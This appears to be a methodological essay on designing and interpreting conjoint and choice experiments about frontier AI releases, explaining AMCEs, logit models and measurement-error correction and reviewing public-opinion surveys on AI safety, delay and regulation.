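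He will fit an ordinary logit and three mixed logits: one with uncorrelated normal coefficients, one with correlated normal coefficients, and one with log-normal coefficients for accuracy, which assumes that everybody wants a more accurate tool. He plans to report all the results and check them against estimates in willingness-to-pay space. The check matters because he may divide the other coefficients by the one for the number of safe children spared from investigation. Some people may hardly mind needless investigations, or even welcome them as a precaution, and their ratios would then be enormous or have the wrong sign.

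The plan allows Bogiatzis-Gibbons to drop the correlated model if the software cannot find a stable solution. By Hess and Rose's argument, some differences in consistency would then appear in the uncorrelated model as differences in the value people place on safeguards. The repeated task would partly address this problem, because he will estimate separate effects for people who give the same answer both times and people who switch. If the switchers' coefficients are all smaller in the same proportion, the likely reason is that they answer less consistently. If only their coefficients for transparency are smaller, they may value it less, or may not have understood what its levels meant.

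Importance scores from this survey would need particular care, because its accuracy levels range from no improvement to the elimination of every error. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) also examines trade-offs between safeguards and accuracy, but with hiring systems that wrongly reject, for example, 10% or 30% of qualified applicants. If accuracy had a larger share of total importance in one survey than in the other, the different accuracy ranges could explain the entire gap.

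## What conjoint averages do and do not show

Most conjoint studies of AI policy report average marginal component effects (AMCEs) rather than estimating a utility model. An AMCE shows how much a given level of an attribute raises or lowers the average chance that people pick a profile. Estimating AMCEs requires far fewer assumptions about how people choose than a logit does, but the averages are easy to misread. For example, the AMCE for restricted access can be negative even when a majority wants access restricted.

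### The average marginal component effect

Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, proposed the AMCE. To see what it means for vetted access, imagine a release with vetted access next to one particular rival, and find the share of people who would choose it. Then change its access to general, leave everything else about both releases as it was, and find the share again. The difference is the effect of vetted access in that one comparison. The AMCE averages this difference over all the comparisons that could arise:

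$$\text{AMCE} = \sum_{s,\,r} \Pr(s, r)\; E\left[\,Y_i(\text{vetted}, s, r) - Y_i(\text{general}, s, r)\,\right]$$

Here $s$ stands for the other attributes of the release, $r$ for all the attributes of its rival, and $\Pr(s, r)$ for how often that combination occurs. $Y_i$ is 1 if person $i$ chooses the release and 0 otherwise, and $E$ is the average over people.

Nobody can observe a person's answers to every version of a task, but random assignment makes this unnecessary. If a computer sets access independently of everything else, releases with vetted access and those with general access appear, on average, alongside the same kinds of alternatives and before the same kinds of respondents. The estimate is then the difference between the two choice rates. If respondents choose 46% of the releases with vetted access and 54% of those with general access, the AMCE of vetted access relative to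 general access is −0.08. A linear regression gives the same number. As with a logit, the analyst should cluster the standard errors by respondent, which also accounts for the fact that choosing one profile means rejecting the other.

A conjoint survey can estimate average effects even when it covers only a tiny part of the possible profiles. Hainmueller and colleagues asked 311 Americans to choose between pairs of presidential candidates described by eight attributes, which allowed 186,624 different candidates. The respondents judged 1,733 pairs, which was enough to estimate that being a Mormon, rather than having no religion, lowered a candidate's chance of being picked by 14 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.

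The estimate is unbiased if three assumptions hold. The first is random assignment, which the researcher controls and which requires that every combination in the average has some chance of appearing. If the agency excluded releases with independent testing but no delay from the survey, the AMCE of testing would cover only releases delayed by six months or more. The other two concern the respondents. A person must make the same choice from a given pair regardless of which pairs she sees before or after it, and regardless of which release is on the left.

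Carry-over between tasks is plausible here, because a risk of 5 in 1,000 may look reassuring to someone who has just seen 10 in 1,000. Researchers usually check for it by estimating the AMCE separately for each task. In a second experiment, about admitting immigrants to the United States, Hainmueller and colleagues found that the penalty for needing an interpreter rather than speaking fluent English ranged from 0.13 to 0.19 across five tasks, a spread that chance could explain. If the check fails, the researcher can use only each person's first task, which would discard seven-eighths of the answers in the agency's survey.

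None of the three assumptions concerns how people decide. Respondents may maximise utility, follow a rule of thumb, or refuse to make trade-offs at all. Those who always pick the lower risk distort a logit's estimate of the acceptable delay, but they do not bias an AMCE. However, because the AMCE is an average, it does not separate them from people who care moderately about risk.

### Marginal means and comparisons between groups

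A marginal mean is the share of profiles with a given level that respondents chose, averaged over the other attributes. In a forced choice between two profiles, a level that makes no difference on average has a marginal mean of 0.5. An AMCE is the difference between the marginal means of a level and a baseline, so unlike a marginal mean, it depends on which baseline the researcher picks.

The baseline matters when researchers compare groups, as Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley (2019) explain in *Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments*. Suppose the agency's survey had produced these marginal means for delay (the figures are invented):

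| Delay before release | Public | Regulators |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 6 months | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 12 months | 0.45 | 0.60 |

The public and regulators both chose 55% of the releases with a six-month delay, but the AMCE of that delay differs between the groups because they disagree about the baselines, immediate release and a 12-month delay. With no delay as the baseline, the AMCE is +0.05 for the public and +0.20 for regulators, which makes regulators seem much keener on a six-month delay. With 12 months as the baseline, it is +0.10 for the public and −0.05 for regulators, which makes regulators seem less keen.

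Leeper and colleagues recommend using marginal means to describe what groups prefer and an overall F-test to check whether the groups differ. The F-test result does not depend on which level is the baseline. A seven-country survey of the public's views on AI also reports marginal means. Comparing groups still requires that they saw the same levels equally often, because a one-year delay looks better when the alternative is two years than when it is no delay.

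### An average against the majority

In a simpler hypothetical survey, releases differ only in testing (independent or developer only) and access (vetted or general). A computer sets each at random with equal chances. All respondents prefer independent testing. Sixty per cent care about testing first and consider access only when the testing is the same, in which case they prefer vetted access. The other 40% care about access first and prefer general access. Respondents choose between identical releases at random, with equal chances.

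For the 60%, access makes no difference in the half of all pairs where the testing differs. In the other half, switching a release from general to vetted access turns a certain loss into an even chance, or an even chance into a certain win. The effect on their choices is therefore $0.5 \times 0.5 = +0.25$. For the 40%, the same switch always costs the release half a win, an effect of −0.50. The AMCE of vetted access is

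$$0.6 \times 0.25 - 0.4 \times 0.50 = -0.05.$$

The average goes against vetted access, although 60% of people prefer it. The four possible contests between a vetted and a general release show where the result comes from:

| Testing of the vetted release | Testing of the general release | Share choosing the vetted release |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Independent | 60% |
| Developer only | Developer only | 60% |
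| Independent | Developer only | 60% |
| Developer only | Independent | 0% |

The vetted release wins three contests out of four, but it loses the last one so heavily that its average share is only 45%.

*What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik, 2022) objects that political scientists often read AMCEs as majority preferences, although an AMCE can point the opposite way. Its example, which Imai (2020) reproduces in *Conjoint Controversy*, has the same structure. Three voters care first about party and then prefer men, while two care first about gender and prefer women. Male candidates win three of their four contests against women, yet the AMCE of being male is −1/15. (It would be −1/20 if identical candidates could meet.) This can happen because the AMCE combines the direction of people's preferences with their intensity.

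Intensity here means only how often an attribute decides a person's choices. In the release example, each person in the 40% counts twice as much as each of the others because access decides twice as many of their choices. The survey does not measure whether they would lose more from vetted access than the others would gain.

Abramson and colleagues also derive bounds on the share of people who prefer a feature, but these can be very wide. With two attributes, access shifts each person's choices by 0.25 or 0.50, assuming her preferred kind of access does not depend on the testing. An AMCE of −0.05 is compatible with any share in favour of vetted access from 27% to 60%. With five two-level attributes, the one a person cares about least shifts her choices by about 0.03, and the same AMCE is compatible with any share from zero to 85%.

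Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2023) reply in *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes*, defending the AMCE as the effect of an attribute on a candidate's expected vote share. This holds however much voters differ from one another. In the example, vetted access does lower support for a release by five points on average, and a party planning a campaign might reasonably want the equivalent figure for its candidates. Imai, who discussed both positions at a conference, judged both sides' claims to be true. In his view, they disagree only about which quantity is useful, which depends on the application.

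Whether the average marginal component effect (AMCE) is useful for a release decision depends on how the agency plans to use it. If a law already settles the testing and the only open question is who gets access, a vote would go 60–40 for vetted access, and the AMCE would predict the wrong winner. If ministers want broad support and are comparing whole packages that differ in both testing and access, the five-point loss is relevant. Neither case justifies the conclusion that the public opposes restricting access, though a reader would probably draw it from an AMCE of −0.05.

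A basic utility model, such as a single logit fitted to the same answers, doesn't solve the problem. The logit would give independent testing a coefficient of about 2.2 and vetted access about −0.3. It would match the average share of 45% exactly, but it would predict that 43%, rather than 60%, choose the vetted release when the testing is the same. A latent-class model with two classes could recover the two groups.

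The agency can also look directly at the tasks where the two releases differ only in access. These make up a quarter of the tasks in the two-attribute survey, but only about 1 in 108 in the original five-attribute survey under full randomisation. At that rate, a thousand respondents with eight tasks each would supply about 74. Adding one such task to every questionnaire would supply the same number with fewer respondents.

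### The choice of distribution

The AMCE in the example also depends on how often the computer drew independent testing. If 90% of releases had it instead of half, two releases would have the same testing 82% of the time. Access would then decide more of the majority's choices, and the AMCE of vetted access would be

$$0.6 \times 0.41 - 0.4 \times 0.50 \approx +0.05.$$

If every release had independent testing, it would be +0.10. Nobody's preferences have changed.

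Similar dependence also occurs in real studies. In the immigration experiment, being a doctor rather than a janitor raised an applicant's chance of admission by 22 points if the applicant had no plans to look for work, but by only 7 points (not statistically significant) if the applicant already had a contract with an employer. The overall effect of being a doctor therefore depends on how many applicants in the survey had contracts.

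Hainmueller and colleagues recommend giving every permitted combination the same weight unless there is a strong reason not to. They add that the analyst can reweight the answers afterwards to match a realistic distribution, as long as the survey covered it. They also warn that someone could choose the weights to get a preferred result. Imai is stricter and tells researchers not to use equal weights without justification.

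Equal weights are hard to justify for AI releases, but so are any others, because there have been few releases and the rules are still changing. A law requiring independent testing, for example, would raise the weight on tested releases from the survey's 50% to 100%. The agency could report the AMCE of vetted access under both the current and proposed rules. If the sign changes, the answer to the access question depends on whether the proposal is adopted.

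Imai notes that without interactions the distribution would not matter and the dispute over majorities would disappear. But even if both groups in the example had additive utilities, with no interaction between testing and access, the AMCE could still change with the distribution. The interaction arises in the choices, because a large enough difference in testing determines the choice regardless of access.

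### Inconsistent answers

Inconsistent choices by respondents shrink average marginal component effects (AMCEs) as well as logit coefficients. The ratio of two AMCEs does not measure a trade-off, so the analyst cannot use ratios to get around this problem and has to measure the inconsistency.

Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, reran eight published political science studies with new respondents. After five tasks, they repeated the first one with the left and right profiles swapped. People chose the same profile 77% of the time on average (73% to 81% across studies), compared with the 50% expected from random choice. Inattention doesn't seem to be the main reason for the inconsistency, since these figures exclude people who failed an attention check. Respondents also didn't seem to recognise the repeated question,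 as none of the 9,472 people across all the project's surveys reported noticing a repeat.

Their correction assumes that each person prefers one of the two profiles but reports the other with probability $\tau$. She gives the same answer twice if both answers are right or both are wrong, so the rate of agreement is

$$R = (1-\tau)^2 + \tau^2.$$

An agreement of 75% implies that about 15% of answers are wrong. Wrong answers move chosen profiles into the rejected pile and rejected ones into the chosen pile, which shrinks every AMCE by the factor $1 - 2\tau$. Some algebra turns this factor into $\sqrt{2R-1}$, so the corrected estimate is

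$$\text{corrected AMCE} = \frac{\text{estimated AMCE}}{\sqrt{2R-1}}.$$

With $R = 0.75$, the analyst divides the estimated AMCE by 0.71. A true AMCE of +0.40 for independent testing would appear in the survey as +0.28, and the correction would restore it to +0.40. Marginal means shrink towards 0.5 in the same way.

The correction enlarges the margin of error by at least the same factor, so it can't turn an uncertain effect into a certain one. It matters most when comparing groups that differ in consistency. Suppose independent testing has an estimated AMCE of 0.15 among the public, who give the same answer to a repeated choice 68% of the time, and 0.16 among regulators, who do so 82% of the time. The corrected figures are 0.25 and 0.20, and the public now appears to care more. Across 1,870 differences between subgroups in the eight studies, the correction enlarged 82%, reduced 12% and reversed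 the sign of 5%. In one reversal, Republicans had seemed more opposed than Democrats to admitting migrants who work as house cleaners, but after the correction Democrats seemed more opposed.

The correction is imprecise when the group is small. If 80 regulators repeat a task and 75% of them give the same answer both times, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 85%. The analyst might then have to multiply the regulators' AMCEs by anything from 1.2 to 1.8.

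Using one error rate for the whole survey is valid only if errors do not depend on what the profiles contain. Clayton and colleagues tested this with 48 different pairs of news articles in two samples. The agreement rates for the pairs correlated at only 0.23 between the samples, which could easily be due to chance. The rates for different types of respondent correlated at 0.85. They conclude that one rate per survey is usually enough, but that each subgroup needs its own rate.

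This is good evidence for ordinary political topics. A survey on AI releases might include pairs in which one release is better on every attribute, and people should rarely make mistakes on those, whatever their error rate on other pairs. The method also treats every change of answer as a mistake, so if some respondents have no settled preference, the correction will produce a precise average of preferences they do not have. Repeating a task can't reveal an error people make both times, such as reading the risk figure as a score in which higher is better.

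The method requires only one extra task. For existing surveys without a repeated task, Clayton and colleagues compare pairs of tasks that happen to share many attribute levels. They plot how often people's choices agree against the number of attributes that differ, and extend the line to zero differences. In all eight studies, the resulting estimate was close to the rate from the repeated task, so researchers could use this approach to reanalyse completed AI surveys.

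### Uses of averages and of utility models

An AMCE measures the average effect of an attribute on choices in a specified set of comparisons. It suits questions such as whether independent testing makes a release more attractive to the public, or whether people react differently to a government tester and a private one. It is also a useful safeguard against a badly specified model, since estimating it doesn't require assuming a form for anyone's utility function.

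AMCEs do not show the rate at which people would trade one attribute for another. In the two-attribute example, independent testing has an AMCE of +0.40 and general access has one of +0.05, but this does not mean that people would trade one for the other at eight to one. The 60% would never give up independent testing to get their preferred kind of access, and the 40% would never accept vetted access to get independent testing.

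Averages also provide little information about how much respondents' preferences vary. Caughey, Katsumata and Yamamoto (2021) acknowledge this limitation in *Item Response Theory for Conjoint Survey Experiments*, even though Yamamoto helped invent the AMCE. *Estimating and Using Individual Marginal Component Effects from Conjoint Experiments* proposes estimating an effect for each respondent, which would show whether an average near zero comes from indifference or from disagreement. But if each person completed eight tasks, the two releases would differ in access in only about four, so each individual estimate would be very rough.

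Utility models are the right tool when the agency needs to know how many months of delay people would accept for a 1-in-1,000 cut in risk, or what share would choose a particular release over two named alternatives. The answers depend on the model's assumptions. With a fully randomised survey, the agency can report AMCEs and fit a mixed logit or latent-class model to the same choices. It should then test the model on particular kinds of pairs, such as those with equal testing, because the single logit reproduced the average perfectly even though it was wrong about the 60%.

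## What the public chooses when safety has a price

A limited search found no discrete choice experiment or conjoint study with frontier model releases as the options, so the agency in the example would have no earlier results to compare with its own. Researchers have asked the public related questions about whether to delay advanced AI, who should run it, which algorithms to ban and what regulation should aim for. The survey closest to a release decision quantified both safety and what would be given up for it, but only in single questions. The conjoint experiments varied several attributes at once but described safety in words rather than numbers.

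### Delay in return for a lower risk

The closest evidence comes from the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA) 2025, in which University of Queensland researchers questioned 933 Australians. Noetel (2026), one of the researchers, reports in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* that 80% would support delaying the development of advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Even a 50-year delay had majority support. Half would refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

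In these contingent valuation questions, people trade time or benefits, rather than money, for safety. Someone who accepts a ten-year delay to cut the risk by 4.5 percentage points, or 45 in 1,000, is accepting about 2.7 months of delay for each 1-in-1,000 reduction. If the 50-year question offered the same cut, those who said yes were accepting over 13 months for each. These figures are minimums, since the same people might have accepted a longer delay. The question also concerned the development of advanced AI as a whole. Delaying the release of one finished model would mean giving up much less, but it would also remove only part of the risk.

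Even these minimum rates assume that people agreed because of the lower risk. Suppose that support for a delay follows a logit:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{yes})}{1-P(\text{yes})} = a + b \times \text{points of risk removed} - c \times \text{years of delay}$$

Here $b$ is the value of removing one percentage point of risk, $c$ is the loss from each year of delay, and $a$ covers every other reason to favour delay, such as fear for one's job or dislike of AI companies. The 80% result gives one equation with three unknowns. The 50-year delay, which offered the same reduction in risk, is reported only as having "majority" support. If that majority were exactly 55%, the two results would give $c = 0.030$ and $a + 4.5b = 1.68$, but they would not separate $a$ from $b$. If $a$ is zero, people would wait more than 12 years for each percentage point of risk removed. If $a$ is 1.68, then $b$ is zero, and just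 as many people would have supported the delay without any reduction in risk.

A choice experiment would separate the two by varying the numbers. The researchers could have told a random half of the sample that the delay would reduce the risk from 5% to 4%, and the other half that it would reduce it to 0.5%. If support had been the same in both halves, the size of the reduction would have had no visible effect on the answers. With 933 respondents, the experiment could have reliably detected a difference in support of about eight percentage points. If the researchers had also varied the length of the delay, they could have estimated $c$, and from it how much delay respondents would accept for a given reduction in risk.

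In the question about a 1% risk, choosing safety means giving up the benefit. In the earlier notation, a person who refuses a 1% probability of harm has a ratio $B/H$ below 0.01, so she considers the catastrophe more than 100 times as bad as the offered benefits are good. Her refusal doesn't reveal the highest risk she would accept, which could be 0.9% or none at all. She may also doubt that AI would solve climate change, in which case her refusal is partly a forecast.

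In a third SARA result, Noetel reports that 94% expect AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. He puts the risk of death at 1 in 30 million per flight, so a 1% risk is 300,000 times as high. If the half who did not refuse the 1% risk accepted it, then at least 44% of the sample both demanded the safety of aviation and accepted a risk of catastrophe far above it. They were not necessarily confused, because the aviation question apparently involved no tradeoff. Nearly everyone will ask for a very strict standard when they give up nothing for it, and many will relax it in return for two extra decades of life.

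Noetel's comparison with aviation also combines a preference with a forecast. He says the risk from AI is at least 4,000 times that of aviation, based on forecasters who put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% to 12%. Multiplying the roughly 150 deaths a year in commercial aviation by 4,000 gives 600,000, which is presumably where he gets his image of five airliners crashing every day. If the forecasters are wrong, the gap could shrink or disappear without any change in what Australians want.

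### Control of the most capable systems

A release decision also determines who can run a model. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) surveyed 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025 through a panel run by RAND, a research organisation. The survey described increasingly capable AI systems and asked "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" Respondents could choose the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight, or none of the above.

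"None of the above" was the most popular single answer. More than half of those who chose another option picked one of the two partnerships. Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as expressing no opinion, which is plausible for a subject few people have thought about. But it could also mean that the respondent trusts nobody with such systems and would rather they did not run at all. The two meanings have very different implications for a release decision, and a follow-up question could have distinguished them, like the two-step question for people who choose to release neither model.

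The same respondents wanted both oversight and American leadership. On a ten-point scale, 78% rated the importance of monitoring the most capable systems at 6 or above, and 72% did the same for the United States being the world leader in AI. At least half therefore rated both that highly. The survey did not make them choose between the two, so it cannot show how many would accept independent monitoring if it slowed American companies down. The monitoring question also mentioned "a responsible entity", which few people would object to.

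Sargent and colleagues used a multinomial logit to estimate how people's ratings predicted their choice of operator, with "none of the above" as the comparison. Each extra point of importance given to monitoring went with 23% higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership and 9% lower odds of choosing private firms. Each extra point given to American leadership went with higher odds of choosing every named operator, including a foreign government, because people who cared more about leadership were less likely to answer "none of the above". Relative to choosing the US government, each extra point for leadership went with about 7% lower odds of choosing a multinational partnership. These are correlations between opinions, and they don't measure what anyone would give up.

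### A choice of which algorithm to ban

*Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology* (Ehret, 2022) reports the conjoint experiment whose response format comes closest to a release decision. Each of 932 respondents in Germany, the United Kingdom, India, Chile and China saw five pairs of algorithms and chose which one in each pair the authorities should prohibit, implicitly permitting the other. Respondents also rated their approval of each algorithm on a seven-point scale.

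Seven attributes described the algorithms:

- the risk of unemployment, in four degrees
- the jobs created, and for whom
- the treatment of private data
- how easily people could understand the algorithm's decisions
- discrimination
- whether it made critical choices between things or between people and things
- the field in which it operated

The study is relevant to what people would give up for safety because it varied the algorithms' economic effects. In the worst case, the algorithm put the respondent and people like them at significant risk of losing their jobs. In other profiles, it created work for manual or skilled occupations. Ehret wanted to know whether people would ban algorithms because of their ethical faults or their economic effects, which often occur together. For example, an algorithm that replaces workers may also discriminate against them, and a simple poll would not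 show which of the two the respondent minded. Ehret assigned the attributes at random so that their effects could be estimated separately.

Ehret found that both the economic and the ethical attributes had strong effects, and that the balance between them varied considerably by country. A release survey that covered only risk and testing would therefore leave out some of what people care about.

The study's results do not carry over directly to frontier models. It averaged 186 respondents per country, fewer than the 200 Orme recommends for each group in a comparison, and recruited them from opt-in panels. The Indian sample was only 30% female and was mostly educated people in cities. Ehret collected the data in 2019, when very few people had used a general-purpose AI system. Respondents also had to ban exactly one algorithm from each pair, even if they would have permitted both or neither.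 The approval ratings partly make up for this.

*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) uses a discrete choice experiment, based on random utility theory, to measure how people weigh ethical principles against each other when they choose between AI systems. It argues that choice experiments give more reliable results than other stated-preference methods because they resemble real choices between products. That argument is weaker for frontier models, since the public does not normally choose which model a company releases. The Australian survey on AI in radiotherapy did include a price in money, but the patients were judging a medical tool whose risks fell mostly on themselves.

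### Safety against innovation in seven countries

The largest conjoint study of AI policy is further from a release decision because its options are regulations. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each proposed regulation had three attributes. It would strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI", either government authorities or technology firms would develop it, and it would apply either nationally or internationally.

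Each respondent completed nine tasks, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Before each set, a short text described benefits and risks of similar weight. For the workplace, the benefits were productivity and economic growth, and the risk was job losses. In each task, respondents chose one of two proposals and rated both on a seven-point scale.

Safety raised the chance that people chose a proposal by 12.5 percentage points compared with innovation, by far the largest effect. Government authority added 2.9 points compared with technology firms, and international regulation added 2.9 points compared with national regulation. The preference for safety hardly varied by subject, at 12.1 points for the workplace, 11.8 for policing and 13.7 for warfare. Government authority added nothing in the workplace but 4.6 points in policing.

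As an average marginal component effect, the figure of 12.5 points includes tasks in which both proposals had the same objective. A more intuitive number is the share $s$ of choices that went to the safety proposal when the other one favoured innovation. The three attributes allow eight proposals, and the software never paired a proposal with itself. Four of the seven possible rivals to any safety proposal therefore favoured innovation. This gives

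$$\text{AMCE} = \frac{4}{7}\,(2s - 1), \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{7}{8} \times 0.125 \approx 0.61.$$

When safety and innovation were directly opposed, respondents chose safety about 61% of the time and innovation 39%. They chose government authority over technology firms by only about 52.5% to 47.5%. For comparison, they picked the proposal on the left 56% of the time, whatever it contained. Each level appeared equally often on both sides, so this habit does not bias the results, but it suggests that quite a few answers were casual. If so, the real preference for safety may be stronger than 61% to 39%.

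These results show whether respondents preferred safety or innovation, but not how much of one they would give up for the other. The proposals did not say how much of either they would provide. Adding numbers would not have been enough, because safety and innovation were two levels of the same attribute, so no proposal offered more of both, or a lot of one for a little of the other. Estimating the trade-off would require making them separate attributes with several levels each.

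The experiment does reveal one trade-off, between a regulation's aim and how it is made. If the effects are added up, a safety proposal written by technology firms at the national level would win about 53% of its contests with an average rival, compared with about 47% for an innovation proposal written by governments at the international level. On average, then, people would rather give up their preferred form of regulation than their preferred objective. Lundgren and Tallberg checked whether adding the effects was reasonable and found only weak signs of interaction between the attributes.

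The ratings were less divided than the choices. Safety raised a proposal's average rating by only 0.22 points on the seven-point scale, and even innovation proposals scored above the midpoint. Respondents preferred regulation for safety, but most didn't oppose regulation for innovation, which a survey that only asked them to choose would not have shown.

The order of the tasks also mattered, but only for the smaller preferences. The preference for safety did not change significantly over the survey. The preference for government authority was 4.0 points stronger in the second set of tasks than in the first, and 2.9 points stronger in the third. It averaged only 2.9 points over all three sets, so it must have been close to zero at the start. The subjects came up in random order, so they cannot explain the change. Perhaps respondents only began to think about who should write the rules after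 seeing the question repeatedly. The agency should expect something similar for attributes that are new to people, such as independent testing.

### Why the countries differ

Results vary widely across the seven countries included in the average. The share in the third column of the table below was calculated in the same way as the 61%. In the fourth column, a negative figure means that respondents preferred technology firms; in the fifth, it means that they preferred national regulation.

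| Country | Safety over innovation (points) | Safety's share in direct contests | Government over firms (points) | International over national (points) | Failed attention check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 69% | 5.2 | 3.4 | 38% |
| Germany | 21.0 | 68% | 5.7 | 4.2 | 40% |
| United States | 16.8 | 65% | 2.8 | 0.4* | 43% |
| South Africa | 14.2 | 62% | −3.0* | 7.0 | 28% |
| Brazil | 9.3 | 58% | −2.6 | 4.6 | 41% |
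| India | 3.0* | 53% | 1.6* | 5.4 | 53% |
| China | 1.3* | 51% | 10.5 | −4.0 | 31% |

(An asterisk marks an effect that is not significantly different from zero at the 5% level.)

Lundgren and Tallberg write that citizens in all seven countries favour safety, but the evidence for India and China is weak. The effects in those two countries are small, and they are significant only without the survey weights, which correct for the shortage of less-educated respondents. The pooled figure of 12.5 points counts each country about equally. If it counted each person equally, it would fall to about 5 points, because almost four-fifths of the people in these countries live in India or China. This difference would be serious for an international body that claimed to speak for the world's public.

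Inattention explains at most some of the variation. The attention check was hard. After a long passage about news habits, respondents had to tick only "radio" and "TikTok", and more than half of the Indian sample failed. Even if everyone who failed had answered the choice tasks at random, the effect among Indians who passed would be only about 6 points, still less than the uncorrected figure for Brazil. China had one of the lowest failure rates and the smallest effect. However, the survey did not repeat a task, so the researchers cannot measure how consistent the answers were in each country.

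The researchers suggest that people in China and India care more about the economic growth that AI may bring. But Chinese respondents were also the most likely to see AI as an opportunity, and across the whole sample, those who considered AI risky had a stronger preference for safety. The proposals state no probabilities, so the gap between Britain and China could reflect different forecasts, different preferences or both.

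The countries rank quite differently on a general question about regulation. When Lundgren and Tallberg asked whether AI requires regulation, Chinese respondents agreed most strongly, averaging 5.6 out of 7, slightly above the British. The two publics seem to want regulation for different purposes. The conjoint results do not show that the Chinese public wants to slow AI down, though a government that saw only the answers to the general question might conclude that it does.

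The researchers conclude that regulation doesn't match what citizens want, especially in the United States. They classify the American approach as innovation-oriented, private and national. But American respondents barely cared whether rules were national or international, and they only slightly preferred government to firms. The mismatch therefore depends almost entirely on safety, and on whether American policy really sacrifices safety for innovation. Defenders of the policy would say that it doesn't, and the survey can't show whether they are right.

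### Richer and better-educated respondents

Lundgren and Tallberg also compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job, with 6,446 people who had none of these. The effect of safety was 8.5 points smaller among the elite, and their preference for government over technology firms was 8.6 points larger. Both differences are highly statistically significant, but the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance and call it exploratory.

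The elite group's weaker preference for safety may arise because affluent professionals expect to gain more from innovation, but it could also reflect the mix of countries in the sample. Nearly half of the Indian respondents and over a third of the Chinese were in the high-income group, compared with about one in eight in Germany, Britain and the United States. India and China also had the largest shares of highly educated respondents, so the elite group probably contains many Indians and Chinese. The pooled comparison cannot rule out that preference for safety in these two countries was weak at every level of society. Chinese respondents also had the strongest preference for government authority, so the mix of countries would push both elite differences in the direction the researchers found. Separate comparisons within each country would show how much of the gap remains.

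Left-right ideology, by contrast, made little difference to any of the three preferences. Views of AI mattered more. People who found its consequences unpredictable, or who expected it to harm them personally, gave more weight to safety.

### The alternative in the question

The preference for safety over innovation does not seem to depend on the conjoint format. In SARA, 72% of Australians said government should put managing risks ahead of driving innovation. The seven-country study did not include Australia, but its British respondents chose safety over innovation in 69% of direct comparisons. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the British respondents also had to consider who would write the rules and at what level. Still, two differently worded surveys in fairly similar countries both found a preference for safety.

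Support for a particular measure is much less stable, because it depends on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute's data-centre questions showed this for a ban, and the same could be true of a delay to AI. Some of the 80% who supported a ten-year delay may have assumed that the alternative was to continue with no new safeguards. Some of them might have preferred a two-year delay with mandatory testing if that had been the other option. A release survey should therefore describe what happens if the respondent rejects the cautious option.

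Leaving out a middle option also makes opinion look more definite. Noetel reports that 74% of Australians worry that government will regulate AI too little and 26% that it will regulate too much. Respondents had to choose one of the two, even if they expected roughly the right amount of regulation, so the result probably overstates how worried the public is.

Whoever writes the questions controls these details. Noetel uses the SARA results to argue for AI-specific laws, including mandatory safety testing and independent audits. His article names no funder and does not give the question wording, so readers cannot tell whether respondents were reminded of the medical or economic benefits they would lose during a ten-year delay. University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) refers to a separate technical report dated 26 November 2025. Lundgren and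 Tallberg registered their hypotheses before analysing the data and published the full questionnaire, which makes it much easier to judge what their respondents had in mind.

All four surveys with detailed results on risk, control, prohibition and regulation also came before the release decisions of 2026. When Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents weighed safety against innovation, no company had yet withheld a model because it could break into major operating systems. The researchers expect preferences to change as people experience the effects of AI, and compare AI with nuclear energy, where accidents have shifted public opinion. News of an accident or a withheld model could change people's forecasts, their preferences or both. The agency could find out which by repeating its choice tasks after a major incident and keeping the stated probabilities the same. If people then accepted more delay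 for the same reduction in risk, their preferences would probably have changed along with their forecasts.

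## Eliciting preferences from regulators and developers

The agency can recruit a thousand members of the public from a survey panel, but only a few dozen officials in the country might ever advise on a frontier release, and few people at each developer approve one. Even at an established regulator, the Dutch Medicines Evaluation Board, researchers who invited every assessor and board member to a survey about diabetes drugs could invite only 79 people, far fewer than the 200 per group that Orme recommends.

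A choice experiment with so few people can detect only strong preferences. By the power calculation used for the public survey, if 40 officials answer eight tasks each, the experiment would reliably detect the effect of changing an attribute's level only if the change shifted a 50–50 choice to about 62–38. With sixteen tasks each, it could detect a shift to about 58–42, but busy people may not finish them. If the 40 officials are the whole unit, the agency has to worry about who is missing from the sample only if some decline. If ten do, they may be the most cautious or the most senior.

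Many regulators and developers will decline to take part. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2025) emailed 7,355 American state legislators about AI policy and got answers from 129 legislative offices, or about 2%. Recruiting through an existing network gets a better response. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 experts, many from a network run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, and 166 took part after three deadline extensions.

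Researchers can recruit self-described AI developers through online panels, but these people rarely make decisions about frontier models. For *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI*, Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer (2025) recruited 414 participants in 43 countries through the survey platform Prolific and forums such as Reddit and LinkedIn. Prolific could not select people by role, so they had to filter by industry.

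Officials and developers also know about real releases, so a profile with vetted access and a high risk of attack will remind them of Claude Mythos Preview, and they may answer about that model instead of the one described. They are also more likely than the public to dispute the numbers. An engineer who thinks nobody can tell a 5 in 1,000 chance from a 10 in 1,000 chance may see no point in comparing them. The agency could first ask for her own estimate of the risk of a recent release, and then ask her to accept the stated figures for the rest of the survey. The agency would then have a separate record of her forecast, and the forecast would be less likely to affect her choices.

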